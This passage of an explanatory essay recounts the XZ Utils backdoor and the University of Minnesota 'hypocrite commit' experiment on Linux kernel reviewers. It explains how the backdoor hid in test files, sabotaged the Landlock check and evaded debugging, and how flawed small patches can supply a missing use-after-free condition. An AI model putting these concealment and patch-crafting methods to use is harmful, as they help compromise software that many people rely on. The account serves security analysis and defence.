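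Collin checked some of these tarballs before release. He noticed that one of the 5.4.4 archives was too large, and Jia Tan replaced it. In 5.4.5 the files had the wrong ownership and permission settings. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had used the wrong packaging command, but Jia Tan wouldn't admit to that, even though saying so would have been the easiest way to end Collin's questions. Collin compared the tarball with one he had built himself, found no other problem and let the release go ahead.

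This comparison could have revealed an altered build script, but Collin made it for a tarball that didn't have one. He doesn't mention a similar comparison for 5.6.0 in his notes. By then he had seen several oddities in Jia Tan's releases that all turned out to be harmless, so another small discrepancy would have been easy to excuse.

### The full stop in the sandbox check

Two parts, the altered build script and the Landlock check, contained something harmful in readable text. Of these, only the Landlock check was in the repository, where anyone could read its diff.

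The XZ Utils build has to check whether the system supports Landlock. The old check looked only for a file that describes the feature to programs. In the commit message, which Velvindron (2024) posted two days after the public warning, Jia Tan explained that this file can be present on systems that lack the necessary functions. This was a real weakness, and Collin recalls that people had discussed the need to fix it. The new check would try to compile a tiny program that mentions the necessary functions.

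The tiny program contained a full stop on a line of its own, which is invalid in C, so it could never compile and the build always treated Landlock as missing. Unless the user had required the sandbox, the build left it out without warning. A contributor who signs as sjw (2024) pointed out the full stop within a day of Freund's message and credited GitHub commenters with finding it.

The dot is very easy to miss because every new line in a diff begins with a plus sign, and this line consisted of only a plus sign and a dot. One commenter on *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* knew the diff disabled the sandbox but still could not see how after reading it. While copying the program out to test it, the commenter accidentally deleted the dot along with the plus signs, so the copy compiled. Collin (2024) fixed the check on 30 March by changing that single line.

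Collin is listed as the committer of this change. Git doesn't verify that field, so somebody could have forged it, but *Timeline of the xz open source attack* considers it more likely that Collin overlooked the typo, since Jia Tan hadn't forged the committer on many other changes. Collin's own audit found no sign of forged committers. Jia Tan wrote the change on 26 February and it entered the repository on 28 February, which is also consistent with Jia Tan sending a patch that Collin then applied.

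The purpose of the sabotage is still unclear. Landlock restricts the xz command, while the SSH backdoor was in the library, so the attacker may have been preparing something else. The practical effect was probably very small, because the typo was in the files for CMake, one of XZ Utils' two build systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* wrongly places it in the configure script. Sjw knew of no distribution that built XZ Utils with CMake and could not reproduce the fault with Autotools, the other build system. If this were the only suspicious change, it could pass for an honest mistake, but Collin calls the check "sabotaged", and given who made the change, that is the more reasonable view.

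### How the parts joined at build time

Building XZ Utils from a tarball takes two steps, and the backdoor used both. The configuration step examines the computer and writes build instructions to suit it. The compilation step follows those instructions to produce the library.

During configuration, the altered build script found the "bad" test sample, then recovered and ran the short script inside it. That script extracted a much longer one from the "good" sample, and none of this appeared on the screen.

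The longer script first checked the build environment. It required Linux on an x86-64 processor, the type found in most servers, along with the GCC compiler, ifunc support and the checksum code it was written to modify. It also checked for signs of a Debian or RPM package build (Fedora and Red Hat use RPM). If any condition failed, the script stopped and the build continued normally.

Freund thought the packaging condition was probably there to hinder investigators. Someone who downloaded the tarball and compiled it by hand would have got a clean library and might have concluded that the tarball was fine. The condition also limited the backdoor to the copies that distributions would ship to their users. But Jonathan Schleifer pointed out that version 5.6.1 looked for its optional extra instructions before it tested any of these conditions, so a later update could have reached people who weren't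 building packages.

If every condition held, the script edited the build instructions. It scattered the new lines among existing ones and used similar names, so a reader would have struggled to notice them. The names make little sense on closer reading. For example, one name suggests a directory but refers to a single file.

During compilation, these added lines ran the hidden script again. This time it extracted about 88 kilobytes of compiled code from the "good" sample and recompiled two of the checksum files so that their ifunc resolvers would call that code. The script changed the source only as it was passed to the compiler, so the files on disk still matched the repository. If the final assembly of the library failed, the script put the original compiled files back. The build compiles the two checksum files normally before the script replaces the results, so Bachmeyer withdrew his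 earlier view that a very observant user might notice the build skipping them.

The resulting library compressed and decompressed files correctly. Even someone who read all the source code in the repository would have read a different program from the one Debian and Fedora had built.

### From the library to the SSH login service

The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on most Linux servers. It belongs to OpenSSH, which doesn't use liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when sshd is ready. The modification uses a systemd library that depends on liblzma, so liblzma was loaded into sshd even though sshd never needed it to compress anything. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS don't make this modification.

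When sshd started, the system called the ifunc resolvers, which started the hidden code. The code continued only if the program was sshd in its usual location and there were no signs of debugging. It then waited until the system looked up the function that sshd uses to check a type of cryptographic key, and replaced that function's address with the address of its own code while the table of function addresses could still be changed. From then on, the hidden code examined each login attempt that used such a key. If the attacker had sent a command in the right form, the server ran it without requiring a login. Other users could log in as usual.

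The honest changes in this chain are easy to overlook. The people who modified sshd had a sensible aim, and systemd's developers had their own reasons for using a compression library. Bachmeyer still blames systemd's design, because sending a simple message that a service has started shouldn't require liblzma. OpenSSH's developers had no reason to review XZ Utils, and someone reviewing a patch to XZ Utils might easily not have known that the library ran inside sshd on some systems.

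On 29 February 2024 a developer proposed that systemd's library stop linking to liblzma, which would close the backdoor's route, and systemd merged the change on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the plan made the attacker hurry. The proposal can't have prompted version 5.6.0, which came out five days earlier, although developers had mentioned the idea in late January. The proposal could help explain the quick repair in March.

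### Which parts an honest person approved

Collin accepted the ifunc patches, which contained no malicious code, and the Landlock change, which contained some that he seems to have missed. OSS-Fuzz approved the fuzzing request because of Jia Tan's position in the project. Collin later judged the ignore-list entry to be correct.

Jia Tan alone approved the files that contained the backdoor and their replacements. Nobody submitted the altered build script as a proposed change, so no reviewer could have rejected it. The XZ case is therefore weak evidence that reviewers overlook malicious code when they read it. The clearest example of such an oversight is the full stop, which the SSH backdoor didn't need.

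A second reviewer might still have helped with the test files. Although the files were binary, the reviewer could simply have asked which test needed them and what program made them. An overworked reviewer might not have asked, though, because the README already contained an explanation that everyone had accepted for years.

Even after the backdoor was discovered, people had trouble telling the harmful commits from the rest. On 1 April 2024 Bachmeyer flagged a February commit as "very suspicious" because it prepared for removing some safety checks from the decompression code. Collin replies in his notes that he had asked for this change himself and had corrected an error in it, and that the Linux kernel had contained comparable code since 2010. The change to the security policy may also have been innocent. Collin writes that he had already asked for simpler reporting forms and that shortening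 the policy seemed reasonable to him.

Collin had to audit the commits down to single characters. He wrote of one formatting commit from November 2023, "It really is just space change, no dots."

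## How the backdoor was found and which checks missed it

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, has worked on the PostgreSQL database for about 15 years, often on its speed. In March 2024 he was measuring the effect of a colleague's change to PostgreSQL, which might slow one common kind of work by 1 or 2 percent. He said on the podcast *Oxide and Friends* (Leventhal and Cantrill, 2024) that his results varied too much between runs to measure such a small difference. So he checked whether something else on the computer was using the processor.

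The remote-login service, sshd, kept starting processes that used a surprising amount of processor time. The machine was open to the internet, where automated programs constantly try to log in, so some activity was normal. But these programs were guessing usernames that didn't exist, which a server should reject almost immediately.

Freund then used a profiler, a tool that records which code the processor spends its time on. Much of the time went to liblzma, the XZ Utils library, which an SSH login has no reason to use. This reminded him of a problem from a few weeks earlier, when the memory checker Valgrind had reported invalid memory writes during his automated PostgreSQL tests after some package updates. He hadn't been able to explain them before he had to travel. His saved command history helped him recall what he had looked at, and he saw that both problems involved the same code. He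 isn't sure he would have investigated the slow logins without the earlier problem.

In his public warning, Freund reported that an attempt to log in under a nonexistent name took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards. Nearly all of the extra time passed while the system was loading sshd's libraries, before sshd's own code began to run. That stage should be quick for sshd, which loads only small libraries, so Freund began to suspect something malicious.

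The backdoor's defences slowed Freund's investigation. The hidden code stopped if it found a setting that terminals normally supply, so sshd was slow when systemd started it but behaved normally when he started it from a terminal. Once he understood this, he could reproduce the delay without running a server. On his older computer, sshd took about half a second to print its help text without that setting and about a hundredth of a second with it.

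Andres Freund found the source by comparing copies of the code. At first he built the library from the archive that GitHub generates automatically, which was clean, so he thought he had built it wrongly. Debian's copy did contain the malicious code, and he started writing a report assuming that Debian's package was the problem. Then he found the same code in the release tarball from XZ Utils itself.

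Freund's initial evidence all came from the running program, not from a suspicious diff. The source code became useful once he knew which library to examine.

### The day between the private and public warnings

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* gives 28 March as the date of discovery, but Freund recalled in the interview that he realised something was wrong a few days before he reported it. On 28 March he privately notified Debian's security team and then a mailing list for the distributions' security staff. He didn't report the fault to XZ Utils because someone there appeared to be responsible. The public warning followed on 29 March.

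The one-day delay was a compromise. Solar Designer, who suggested it, explained that some distributions used the time to prepare safe packages, so their users could install an update as soon as they heard the news. Nobody knew how the attacker would react. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy would have preferred immediate public discussion. Freund replied that he would have hesitated to write to the private list if its members had no time to prepare.

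Richard Jones, who handled the XZ Utils update for Fedora, had to race to fix the problem overnight after an "inadvertent break of the embargo" on disclosing the backdoor, according to a comment of his quoted in Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor: "That was a close one"*.

### Packagers, fuzzing and build machines

Distribution packagers handled the malicious tarball directly but had little reason to distrust it. Fedora 40 had adopted version 5.6.0 at the XZ author's request, and in early March Jones (2024) told other Fedora developers that it was "supposed to be a safe change". Jia Tan had started emailing him about it on 27 February and, Jones wrote after the discovery, was "very insistent". At Debian, Hans Jansen requested version 5.6.1 on 25 March, and messages from other addresses with no known history supported the request. Debian adopted the new version two days later.

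Jones thought that even days of inspecting the tarball would probably not have exposed the backdoor. That is plausible for someone reading the whole archive without suspecting anything in particular. Comparing the altered helper file with Gnulib's original would have been much easier, but the packager would have needed a reason to pick that file.

OSS-Fuzz didn't detect the backdoor. Its ordinary builds would not have contained it, because it went only into Debian and RPM package builds. A backdoored library also still decompressed files correctly.

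The distributions' build machines met every condition the malicious script required. They compiled the tarball, produced a working package and gave no warning. Freund eventually noticed that the compiler was processing the same source file twice. He found the extra commands with a mode of the build tool that lists commands without running them. The usual build output hid these commands, so someone checking an ordinary build log would probably have missed them.

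### The memory errors that looked like a bug

Valgrind came closest to exposing the backdoor before Freund's investigation. On 4 March, Scott (2024) reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* that about 130 of the PCP project's roughly 1,000 tests had started failing over the weekend on Rawhide, Fedora's development version. The failing tests used Valgrind, and a new version of liblzma had just arrived.

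The errors came from a mistake in the backdoor. Programs keep their functions' working data in an area of memory called the stack. The hidden code was written for a particular stack layout, and when the layout differed, the code wrote outside the space it was allowed to use.

Jones couldn't reproduce the Valgrind errors with some of XZ Utils' own tests. Later that day he saw them in another project and reduced the problem to a program that only loaded liblzma. Valgrind still reported 112 errors. The errors stopped when Jones rebuilt the package without ifunc, but he considered this a workaround and left the bug report open.

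When Jones turned off ifunc, he disabled the backdoor without knowing it existed, because the malicious script ran only with ifunc on. Reports of the errors also reached Jia Tan, who responded with a supposed fix and replacement test files. On 9 March Jones noted that version 5.6.1 fixed the errors, and Fedora closed the report.

Bisection would not have helped much here because it compares versions built from the repository, and none of those builds contained the backdoor. A developer could have tested every commit without reproducing the fault that users saw in the packaged version.

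Mark Wielaard, a Valgrind developer, read Jia Tan's supposed fix after the public warning. He called the explanation "somewhat plausible" and doubted that he would have recognised it as suspicious. Valgrind sometimes mishandles ifunc, so an error in the tool was a reasonable guess. But he saw no good reason for the problem to appear only under Valgrind, and he noticed that the later change to the test files seemed to be what actually fixed it. A reviewer could have asked how new compression samples could fix a memory error in unrelated programs.

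Mark W. (2024) urged Valgrind users to always investigate such errors, and Jones had done so. Within a day he had reproduced the fault, isolated it and protected Fedora users from it. He then accepted the maintainer's explanation, as packagers normally do with an ordinary bug.

### The change to systemd

A change to systemd would have cut the backdoor's route into sshd. It made systemd's library load compression libraries only when it needed them. Since sshd never asks systemd to read compressed logs, it would no longer have loaded liblzma by this route. The developer wanted to shrink the system image that Linux uses while starting up, according to the request quoted by Alexander (2024).

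Systemd's developers merged the change on 5 March, but it had not reached users when Freund published his warning. It would probably have defeated this backdoor in any distribution that adopted it. The commenter nix (2024) argued this in *A backdoor in xz*, replying to someone who thought the change would only make the dependency harder to see. Another commenter agreed, but correctly added that an attacker could find other uses for a compromised liblzma.

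Like Beaumont, Freund suspects that the coming change made the attackers hurry. The malicious samples entered the repository roughly 20 hours before the release, and the backdoor was much slower than it needed to be. Both are evidence of haste, but they don't establish its cause.

### How far the release spread

Version 5.6.0 entered Debian's unstable branch on 26 February and its testing branch on 5 March. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March. Two days later it paused package building to rebuild its build machines from the stable release, apparently as a precaution. openSUSE reported that its Tumbleweed and MicroOS systems, which receive new software continuously, included the compromised release from 7 to 28 March.

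Red Hat announced that the affected versions had shipped in Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta. But Jones explained that Fedora 40 kept version 5.6.0 with ifunc disabled, because the beta was under a freeze that limited further changes. The first builds of 5.6.0 for Fedora 40 did contain the fault, though according to the bug report they never entered its stable packages. Rawhide, which would become Fedora 41, moved to 5.6.1 on 9 March with ifunc turned back on, so Jones's workaround had protected it for less than a week.

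The backdoor didn't reach Debian's stable release, openSUSE Leap or SUSE Linux Enterprise, the systems that ordinary servers are more likely to run. It didn't reach Ubuntu's stable releases either. On 28 March, the day Freund warned the distributions, Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1. Arch Linux had packaged 5.6.1, but its version of sshd doesn't load liblzma.

Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (August 2025) identified 12 Debian container images on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor. A container image packages a program with the operating-system files it needs, and developers often build new images on top of existing ones. Binarly found more images built on the compromised Debian ones, bringing the total to more than 35. Several had the newest tag available in their repositories.

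That number is a minimum because Binarly checked only a small, manually chosen selection of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories. It looked at Debian images because Debian keeps its old ones on Docker Hub, so the number of affected Fedora or openSUSE images is unknown.

Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the images, but the maintainers left them in place as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. The immediate danger is limited, because an attacker would need the backdoor's private key and network access to a container running an SSH server. But Binarly has a fair point that someone can build on an old image without checking what it contains. Binarly sells scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in finding such cases, but others can check the image identifiers it published.

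### Luck and openness

Soon after the public warning, a commenter on the Linux news site LWN argued that a slow login had saved everyone from disaster and that "we just got very, very lucky". Freund agreed in a reply that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences" (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*). He needed an unusually quiet computer, his machine was receiving login attempts from strangers, and he happened to remember an unexplained error from weeks before.

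The attackers' choices also helped Freund. To avoid leaving readable names in the compiled code, they used a slow method to identify the functions they wanted, and they applied it to far more functions than Freund thought necessary. He told Leventhal and Cantrill that a simpler version might have added only tens of milliseconds, and that with less obfuscation he probably would not have noticed anything. This is strong evidence that luck played a part in the discovery, since a modest improvement to the backdoor could have removed the symptom that led to it.

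The case for openness is that Freund could investigate once he was suspicious. He had no position in XZ Utils and described himself as "*not* a security researcher", yet he could examine the library, build his own copy and compare Debian's source with the original release. Florian Weimer then isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to find vulnerable systems, which was ready in time for the public warning. With a closed product, Freund might have had to report a slow library to its supplier and wait for an explanation. That explanation can be misleading if it comes from the attacker, as happened with Fedora's Valgrind errors.

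But the test samples and tarballs were public for almost five weeks before Freund's private warning, and no one had publicly identified the malicious code in them. The open project had also allowed a stranger to become the maintainer who published them. Freund began investigating because of a performance problem, and the project's openness made the investigation possible.

It is harder to say what would have happened without Freund. At least three people independently saw the Valgrind errors, so he was not the only one to see signs of the backdoor. But version 5.6.1 was meant to remove those errors, and Xygeni doubts many people would have worried about a login taking 800 milliseconds instead of 300. More administrators might have noticed the delay after a stable release, but by then the backdoor would already have been on their servers.

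Xygeni gives much of the credit to the distributions' practice of trying new versions in development branches before moving them to stable ones. This kept the release off most production systems in the weeks before Freund found the backdoor, but it would have protected them less if nobody had investigated the symptoms during that time. How often similar attacks escape notice is unknown, because a backdoor that causes no bug or delay may never be found.

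## The experiment on Linux kernel reviewers

Jia Tan added the files that held the XZ backdoor without needing anyone else's approval. In August 2020, Wu and Lu had tested the review process of the Linux kernel, where a maintainer must approve every patch from an outsider. They tried to create a use-after-free memory error.

A running program requests memory and frees it, or returns it to the system, when it no longer needs it. The program finds each piece of memory through a pointer, which stores its address. The pointer still holds that address after the memory is freed, and a use-after-free happens when the program follows it. By then the system may have reused the memory for something else, so the program reads or overwrites unrelated data and may crash. An attacker who can control what fills the freed memory may be able to take over the program or, if the bug is in the kernel, the whole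 machine.

### Vulnerabilities with a missing condition

For a use-after-free to occur, code must free a piece of memory and use it, and the use must come after the free. Wu and Lu call code that meets some but not all of these conditions an immature vulnerability. It is harmless as it stands, and bug-finding tools may not report it because there is no bug yet. A small patch can then supply the missing conditions. If the patch also fixes a real but minor fault, so that it looks like an improvement, Wu and Lu call it a hypocrite commit.

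Kellermann's pipe bug was an immature vulnerability in this sense from 2016 until 2020.

Wu and Lu collected 138 kernel vulnerabilities introduced by honest minor patches, which they define as patches that change fewer than 30 lines and add no new feature. Each patch had supplied a condition that the vulnerability still lacked, and they sorted the patches by the type of condition. In 36.4% of cases the patch put something into a dangerous state, for example by freeing it. In another 36.4% it left something without a state it needed, such as a starting value. The patch added a use of something in a dangerous state in 21.6% of cases and disturbed the order of events in 5.7%. Minor patches caused 9.8% of the kernel vulnerabilities whose origin Wu and Lu could trace.

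Their analysis programs also flagged more than 6,000 possible immature use-after-frees in the kernel. Wu and Lu read 200 reports by hand while choosing their test cases, so the total counts unconfirmed candidates.

They argue, in part, that the kernel's developers let these weaknesses accumulate by turning away preventive patches. The written rule they cite, that a patch must fix a real bug, applies only to stable releases, so it doesn't prove much about the mainline. The reply to their findings is better evidence. The kernel developers told them that they would not take preventive patches and would fix code only when it went wrong. That policy is easy to defend when developers already have more patches than they can read, but it means that the missing condition may be all that protects a piece of code.

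### The fix that created CVE-2019-12819

One of the 138 vulnerabilities, CVE-2019-12819, came from a patch that added a single line and went unnoticed for five years. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability.)

The line is in a function that registers a "bus", here a channel through which the kernel manages network hardware. For many such objects, the kernel keeps a reference count, the number of parts of the kernel still using the object. Code adds one to the count when it starts using the object and subtracts one when it finishes. When the count reaches zero, the kernel frees the object automatically. Programmers often forget to subtract, so the count never reaches zero and the memory is never freed.

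The function seemed to have this fault. If registration failed, it printed an error message and returned an error code without releasing its reference. The patch added the subtraction between the message and the return.

A reviewer who read the diff saw a failed registration, an error message, the added line and the return. Balancing the count after an error is standard practice in the kernel, so a reviewer who knew the conventions had good reason to approve the patch, perhaps more reason than one who didn't.

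The code that made the patch dangerous was outside the diff. When registration fails, a separate cleanup function also runs, which uses the bus and then frees it. This was safe while the bus still existed. The patch gave up the last reference to the bus, which freed it before the cleanup function ran. The function then used memory that the kernel might have reallocated, and freed it a second time. In Wu and Lu's terms, the later use and the order of events were already present, and the patch added the missing early free.

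To object, a reviewer would have had to know that this was the last reference, that dropping it would free the bus, and that the cleanup function would still run after a failure. The new line called "put_device", whose name doesn't indicate that it can free anything. Ordinary testing was also unlikely to reveal the fault, because the new line ran only when registration failed.

The patch's author meant no harm, and the reviewer may have been competent. Wu and Lu wanted to find out whether someone could produce the same result on purpose.

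### Three small patches and a promise

Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they used an analysis tool to find three immature vulnerabilities, each missing a condition, and three real minor faults that a patch could connect to them. For each fault, they wrote an incorrect fix of fewer than five lines that would supply the missing condition, and a correct fix to send afterwards.

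The paper describes the three cases in simplified code, with function names removed. One patch added a missing error message that would use an object another function might already have freed. Another fixed a memory leak but freed memory that the calling function still expected to use. The last corrected a reference count but lowered the count one line too early, before the code had finished with the object.

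Wu and Lu sent the patches under false names from Gmail addresses. As a safeguard, they planned to wait until a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply the correct fix.

This safeguard relied on a delay between a maintainer's approval and the merge. Kernel maintainers often announce both at once, as Viro did when he answered Kellermann's patch with "Applied". If a maintainer did this with a faulty patch, the warning would arrive after the code had entered that maintainer's copy of the kernel. It could still stop the patch from going further, but only if the researchers sent it promptly and made the danger clear.

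### What happened to each patch

In the paper, Wu and Lu write that in all three cases maintainers "explicitly acknowledged and confirmed to not move forward with the incorrect patches". They never state how many patches the maintainers approved. But their procedure was to reveal the flaw only after an approval, so a reader would naturally conclude that maintainers had approved all three patches and that the researchers had then stopped the patches from going further.

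Few outsiders could check this at first, because Wu and Lu had hidden the details, partly to protect the maintainers' identities. In April 2021 kernel developers found the emails by searching the public archives. The researchers then asked the people in those threads for consent and published *Full disclosure* on 27 April. It lists five patches from two anonymous addresses, three of them buggy and two valid. They say the fifth patch was not part of the study.

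The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of ten kernel developers, reviewed all five patches. Its findings appeared on 5 May in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021), which keeps the researchers' numbering rather than the order in which the patches arrived.

| Patch | Sent in 2020 | False name | First reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
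| 1 | 20 August | George Acosta | After 7 days | The maintainer accepted it; the change was valid |
| 2 | 9 August | James Bond | After 7 hours | The maintainers rejected it |
| 3 | 20 August | George Acosta | After 4.5 hours | A reviewer found it incorrect and suggested corrections |
| 4 | 21 August | James Bond | After 6 days | The driver's maintainer found it incorrect and suggested corrections |
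| 5 | 4 August | James Bond | None recorded | The maintainer ignored it; the researchers call it a genuine fix outside the study |

So reviewers rejected every faulty patch, and the only patch they approved was correct. The board members were judging their own community's work, and one of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, had led the response to the university. But the emails are public and the board links to each thread, so readers can check its findings.

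Patch 2 was a poor test of whether reviewers could spot a flaw, because it repeated an earlier patch to the same code, whose faults were notorious enough to have inspired a conference talk. It is probably the memory-leak case in the paper, since both cited an automatic bug-finding tool. The maintainers recognised it quickly and also noticed that "James Bond" was a false name. According to the board, this is why the maintainer responsible for patch 5 ignored that patch weeks later. Some kernel developers had spotted the false name by 10 August, but the driver maintainer who received patch 4 from "James Bond" on 21 August still reviewed it in good faith, evidently either unaware of the warning sign or not put off by it.

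The reviewer who replied to patch 3 took the sender for a beginner and explained how to correct the patch. The sender never used the suggestions and sent nothing further in that area, although the researchers had promised to follow up with a correct fix. The sender did reply about patch 4, admitting that the attempt was wrong and apologising for the bother.

### The patch that a maintainer accepted

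The accounts disagree most about the error-message patch. Acosta (2020) proposed adding one line to a driver for a Cavium device, to show users an error message when the driver failed to reserve the memory it needed. Herbert Xu, the maintainer, replied on 28 August, "Patch applied. Thanks."

Under their procedure, Wu and Lu should now have warned Xu. About eighteen hours later, Acosta wrote that he had "just noticed a small potential issue" with the order of two calls, one switching the device off and the other printing the message, and asked whether it would be better to print first. He did not say that the patch contained a planted flaw or ask Xu to withdraw it. Xu (2020) replied, "I don't think it matters."

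He was right, because the new message uses the kernel's record of the device, and switching a device off does not free that record. Biggers (2021), in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, matched the patch to the first hypocrite commit shown in the paper and concluded that the patch's author had apparently misunderstood what the switching-off function does. Wu and Lu instead write in the paper that a different function running at the same moment might already have freed the record. But the existing line just before the new one needs the same record, so that danger, if real, existed before the patch.

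The patch became a commit in the kernel's repository, and by April 2021 it was in the mainline. But Wu and Lu had written in the paper, and again in their clarifications, that none of the flawed patches had become a commit in any branch. The claim is true if the error-message patch doesn't count as flawed. If so, they should not have presented it as their first example of a hypocrite commit. Biggers called the episode doubly incompetent, since the author had failed to write a malicious patch and then apparently failed to notice that it had been merged. The board said it was unclear why Wu and Lu had called the change incorrect.

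The patch counts don't match either, since the paper describes three and the university later counted four in the study. If the three faulty ones are patches 2, 3 and 4, the paper's error-message example is not among them. If the paper's three include the error message, one of its three vulnerabilities never existed. Neither reading is consistent with maintainers having approved three faulty patches.

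The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepted the board's report, adding one missing email address, and acknowledged that one of the four patches was valid. But it claimed that all four had been "stopped before making it past the review stage", which is wrong because Xu applied one of them.

Kroah-Hartman reportedly told The Verge that one of the patches had reached the kernel's repositories. The archive supports this, but it does not mean that a vulnerability got in. When Kroah-Hartman (2021) proposed removing the line on 28 April, he told kernel developers that the submission had turned out to be correct. He wanted it removed because it had been submitted under a false name, and the kernel's developers do not knowingly accept anonymous contributions. He noted that the kernel would lose no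 functionality. Xu agreed.

### The April 2021 patches and the ban

The public dispute began with patches that were not part of the experiment. On 6 April 2021, after being quiet for about seven months, the Minnesota group sent five new patches of poor quality to the kernel lists. Edge (2021) reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* that two developers of NFS, the kernel's network file system, had questioned one of them, and that Kroah-Hartman saw the patch as part of a kind of attack. By then the abstract of Wu and Lu's paper had been public for months.

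On 20 April Kroah-Hartman told the senders to stop using maintainers for research. One researcher denied that the patches were related to the earlier study. Kroah-Hartman was not persuaded and asked other maintainers to reject everything from the university. The next day he proposed reverting the patches already accepted from university addresses, which led developers to re-examine 435 commits. In its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the university's computer science department confirmed the ban and suspended the research.

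Three days later, the researchers Lu, Wu and Aditya Pakki apologised unconditionally for the experiment in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), published by the University of Minnesota. They said the April patches came from a new project that looked for bugs introduced by other people's patches, and were meant to fix the bugs it found.

This explanation is very likely true. The group now had good reason to be careful, and the board later described the belief that it had resumed sending compromised code as a "perception". Biggers had already written on 22 April that he personally didn't think the new patches were malicious, although he felt that their authors had lost the benefit of the doubt. That seems fair, because a maintainer who received a bad patch from this group in April 2021 had no quick way to tell a clumsy fix from another test. The group had deceived maintainers before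 and had still not said which patches it had used.

The suspicion lasted too long. On 29 April, five days after the apology, a message accompanying more reverts still described commits from the university as sent in "bad faith" to test the community. Machek (2021) objected that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the kernel's developers owed the researchers an apology too. According to a reply that Machek quoted, Kees Cook, who had posted the board's report, conceded that the wording was "sub-optimal".

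Kroah-Hartman responded coolly to the open letter. It's FOSS reported that he referred the researchers to a Linux Foundation letter listing what the university must do to regain trust. The researchers withdrew the paper on 26 April. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, had accepted it the previous November.

By 9 May relations were much better. Cook (2021) thanked Lu for the apology and for the group's earlier bug fixes, adding that few researchers who study the kernel send patches. The two sides were discussing mentoring for researchers. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) summarised the board's recommendations, which included a guide to good practice for researchers who work with the kernel and an internal review of the university's patches before its members send them.

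### Consent and the maintainers' time

Security researchers began criticising the study's ethics well before the ban, when Lu shared the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020. In December, a group of them wrote to the conference. Their main objection was that Wu and Lu had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent.

The maintainers also lost time, which the board called the scarcest resource in the kernel community. In its report, the board singled out the reviewer of patch 3, who was trying to teach a supposed beginner who already knew the patch was bad. The board called this "especially hurtful" because the sender came from a university. The false names also broke the kernel's rules on signing off patches.

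Wu and Lu answered that they were studying the patching process, not individuals, and had collected no personal information. The university's institutional review board, which examines research on people, agreed that this was not human research and issued an exemption letter. But Wu and Lu had not consulted the board before the experiment, so its review could not have protected the maintainers. In their clarifications, they acknowledged that they had not thought a review necessary at the time and called this an important lesson.

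The reasoning behind it is also hard to accept. The process that Wu and Lu tested consists almost entirely of people reading email, and the experiment deceived those people about who was writing and why. One commenter under the LWN article, who had helped to raise the complaint with the conference, argued that wasted time counts as harm and that deliberate deception further raises the standard such research must meet. David A. Wheeler cited the 1979 Belmont Report, which treats informed consent as essential and is the basis of the US rules for federally funded research on human subjects.

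Another commenter thought the outrage was exaggerated. His employer regularly sends staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and he saw little resemblance between such tricks and the medical abuses that research codes were written to prevent. He was right that the harms differ greatly in size. But, as someone replied, a senior person at a company approves a phishing test, and the staff have usually accepted monitoring as a condition of their work. Nobody with authority over the kernel had approved the experiment on its reviewers.

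The more serious defence is that asking would have ruined the experiment. In their open letter, the researchers explained that maintainers who knew about the study would have been looking out for the patches. This is true of the maintainers who would receive them, but it is a much less convincing reason to ask nobody. Wu and Lu could have confidentially approached Torvalds or the advisory board, who could have decided whether the test was acceptable and blocked the patches from the mainline if the warnings failed. The individual reviewers still would not have consented, but someone other than the experimenters would have been responsible for their interests. The researchers came close to accepting this when they wrote that they should have found a way to consult the community.

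Wu and Lu had told the kernel's developers in general terms that malicious contributors could introduce bugs, and they reported their findings before submitting the paper. They kept the patches short and tied them to real faults so that reviewing them would take little time and do some good. The benefit seems to have been small, since the kernel gained only one error message, which Kroah-Hartman removed.

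### How much three patches can prove

No reviewer accepted a patch that contained a use-after-free bug, so Wu and Lu were wrong to say their experiment showed that introducing such bugs through small patches was practical. The board concluded instead that the kernel's review "worked as intended", but three patches are too few to show that.

If reviewers missed such patches half the time, they would still catch three out of three one time in eight. If they missed 63% of them, they would catch all three about one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard the result is compatible with even that high a failure rate. If maintainers had instead approved all three faulty patches, as the paper suggests, the uncertainty would have been just as wide, and the true approval rate could have been as low as 37%.

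The patches were neither independent nor typical, although this arithmetic assumes both. One copied a known mistake, and two of the faulty ones carried the name of a fictional spy. Wu and Lu chose cases that looked hard to catch, which makes the rejections a little more impressive. But they misunderstood the code in at least one case, so a more skilled attacker might have done better.

Nobody doubted that a flawed patch can get through review, and a single success would have been enough to show it. A critic quoted in Dark Reading's *University Suspends Project After Researchers Submitted Vulnerable Linux Patches* said that the study showed nothing particularly new, since kernel developers already introduce bugs by accident in their normal work. The patch behind CVE-2019-12819 is a better demonstration that flawed patches get through than anything Wu and Lu sent, and it required no deception.

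The historical cases support part of Wu and Lu's argument. A reviewer cannot see intent in a diff, so a flaw that gets past review in an honest patch could presumably also get past review in a malicious one. But Wu and Lu concede that their three vulnerabilities might not have been exploitable, and a real attacker would have to find a flaw that was useful as well as easy to overlook. The catch rates they calculated from years of past patches are better evidence of how often reviewers miss flaws than their live test is, though those figures also have problems.

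## How often review misses a flaw

Three test patches could not show how often kernel maintainers miss a flaw, but the kernel's history contains many more cases. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free errors from January 2015 to August 2020 and sorted them into two groups. In one group, maintainers noticed the error during review and kept the patch out. In the other, they merged the patch and the error came to light later. The catch rate is the share that maintainers noticed in time:

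catch rate = caught / (caught + merged)

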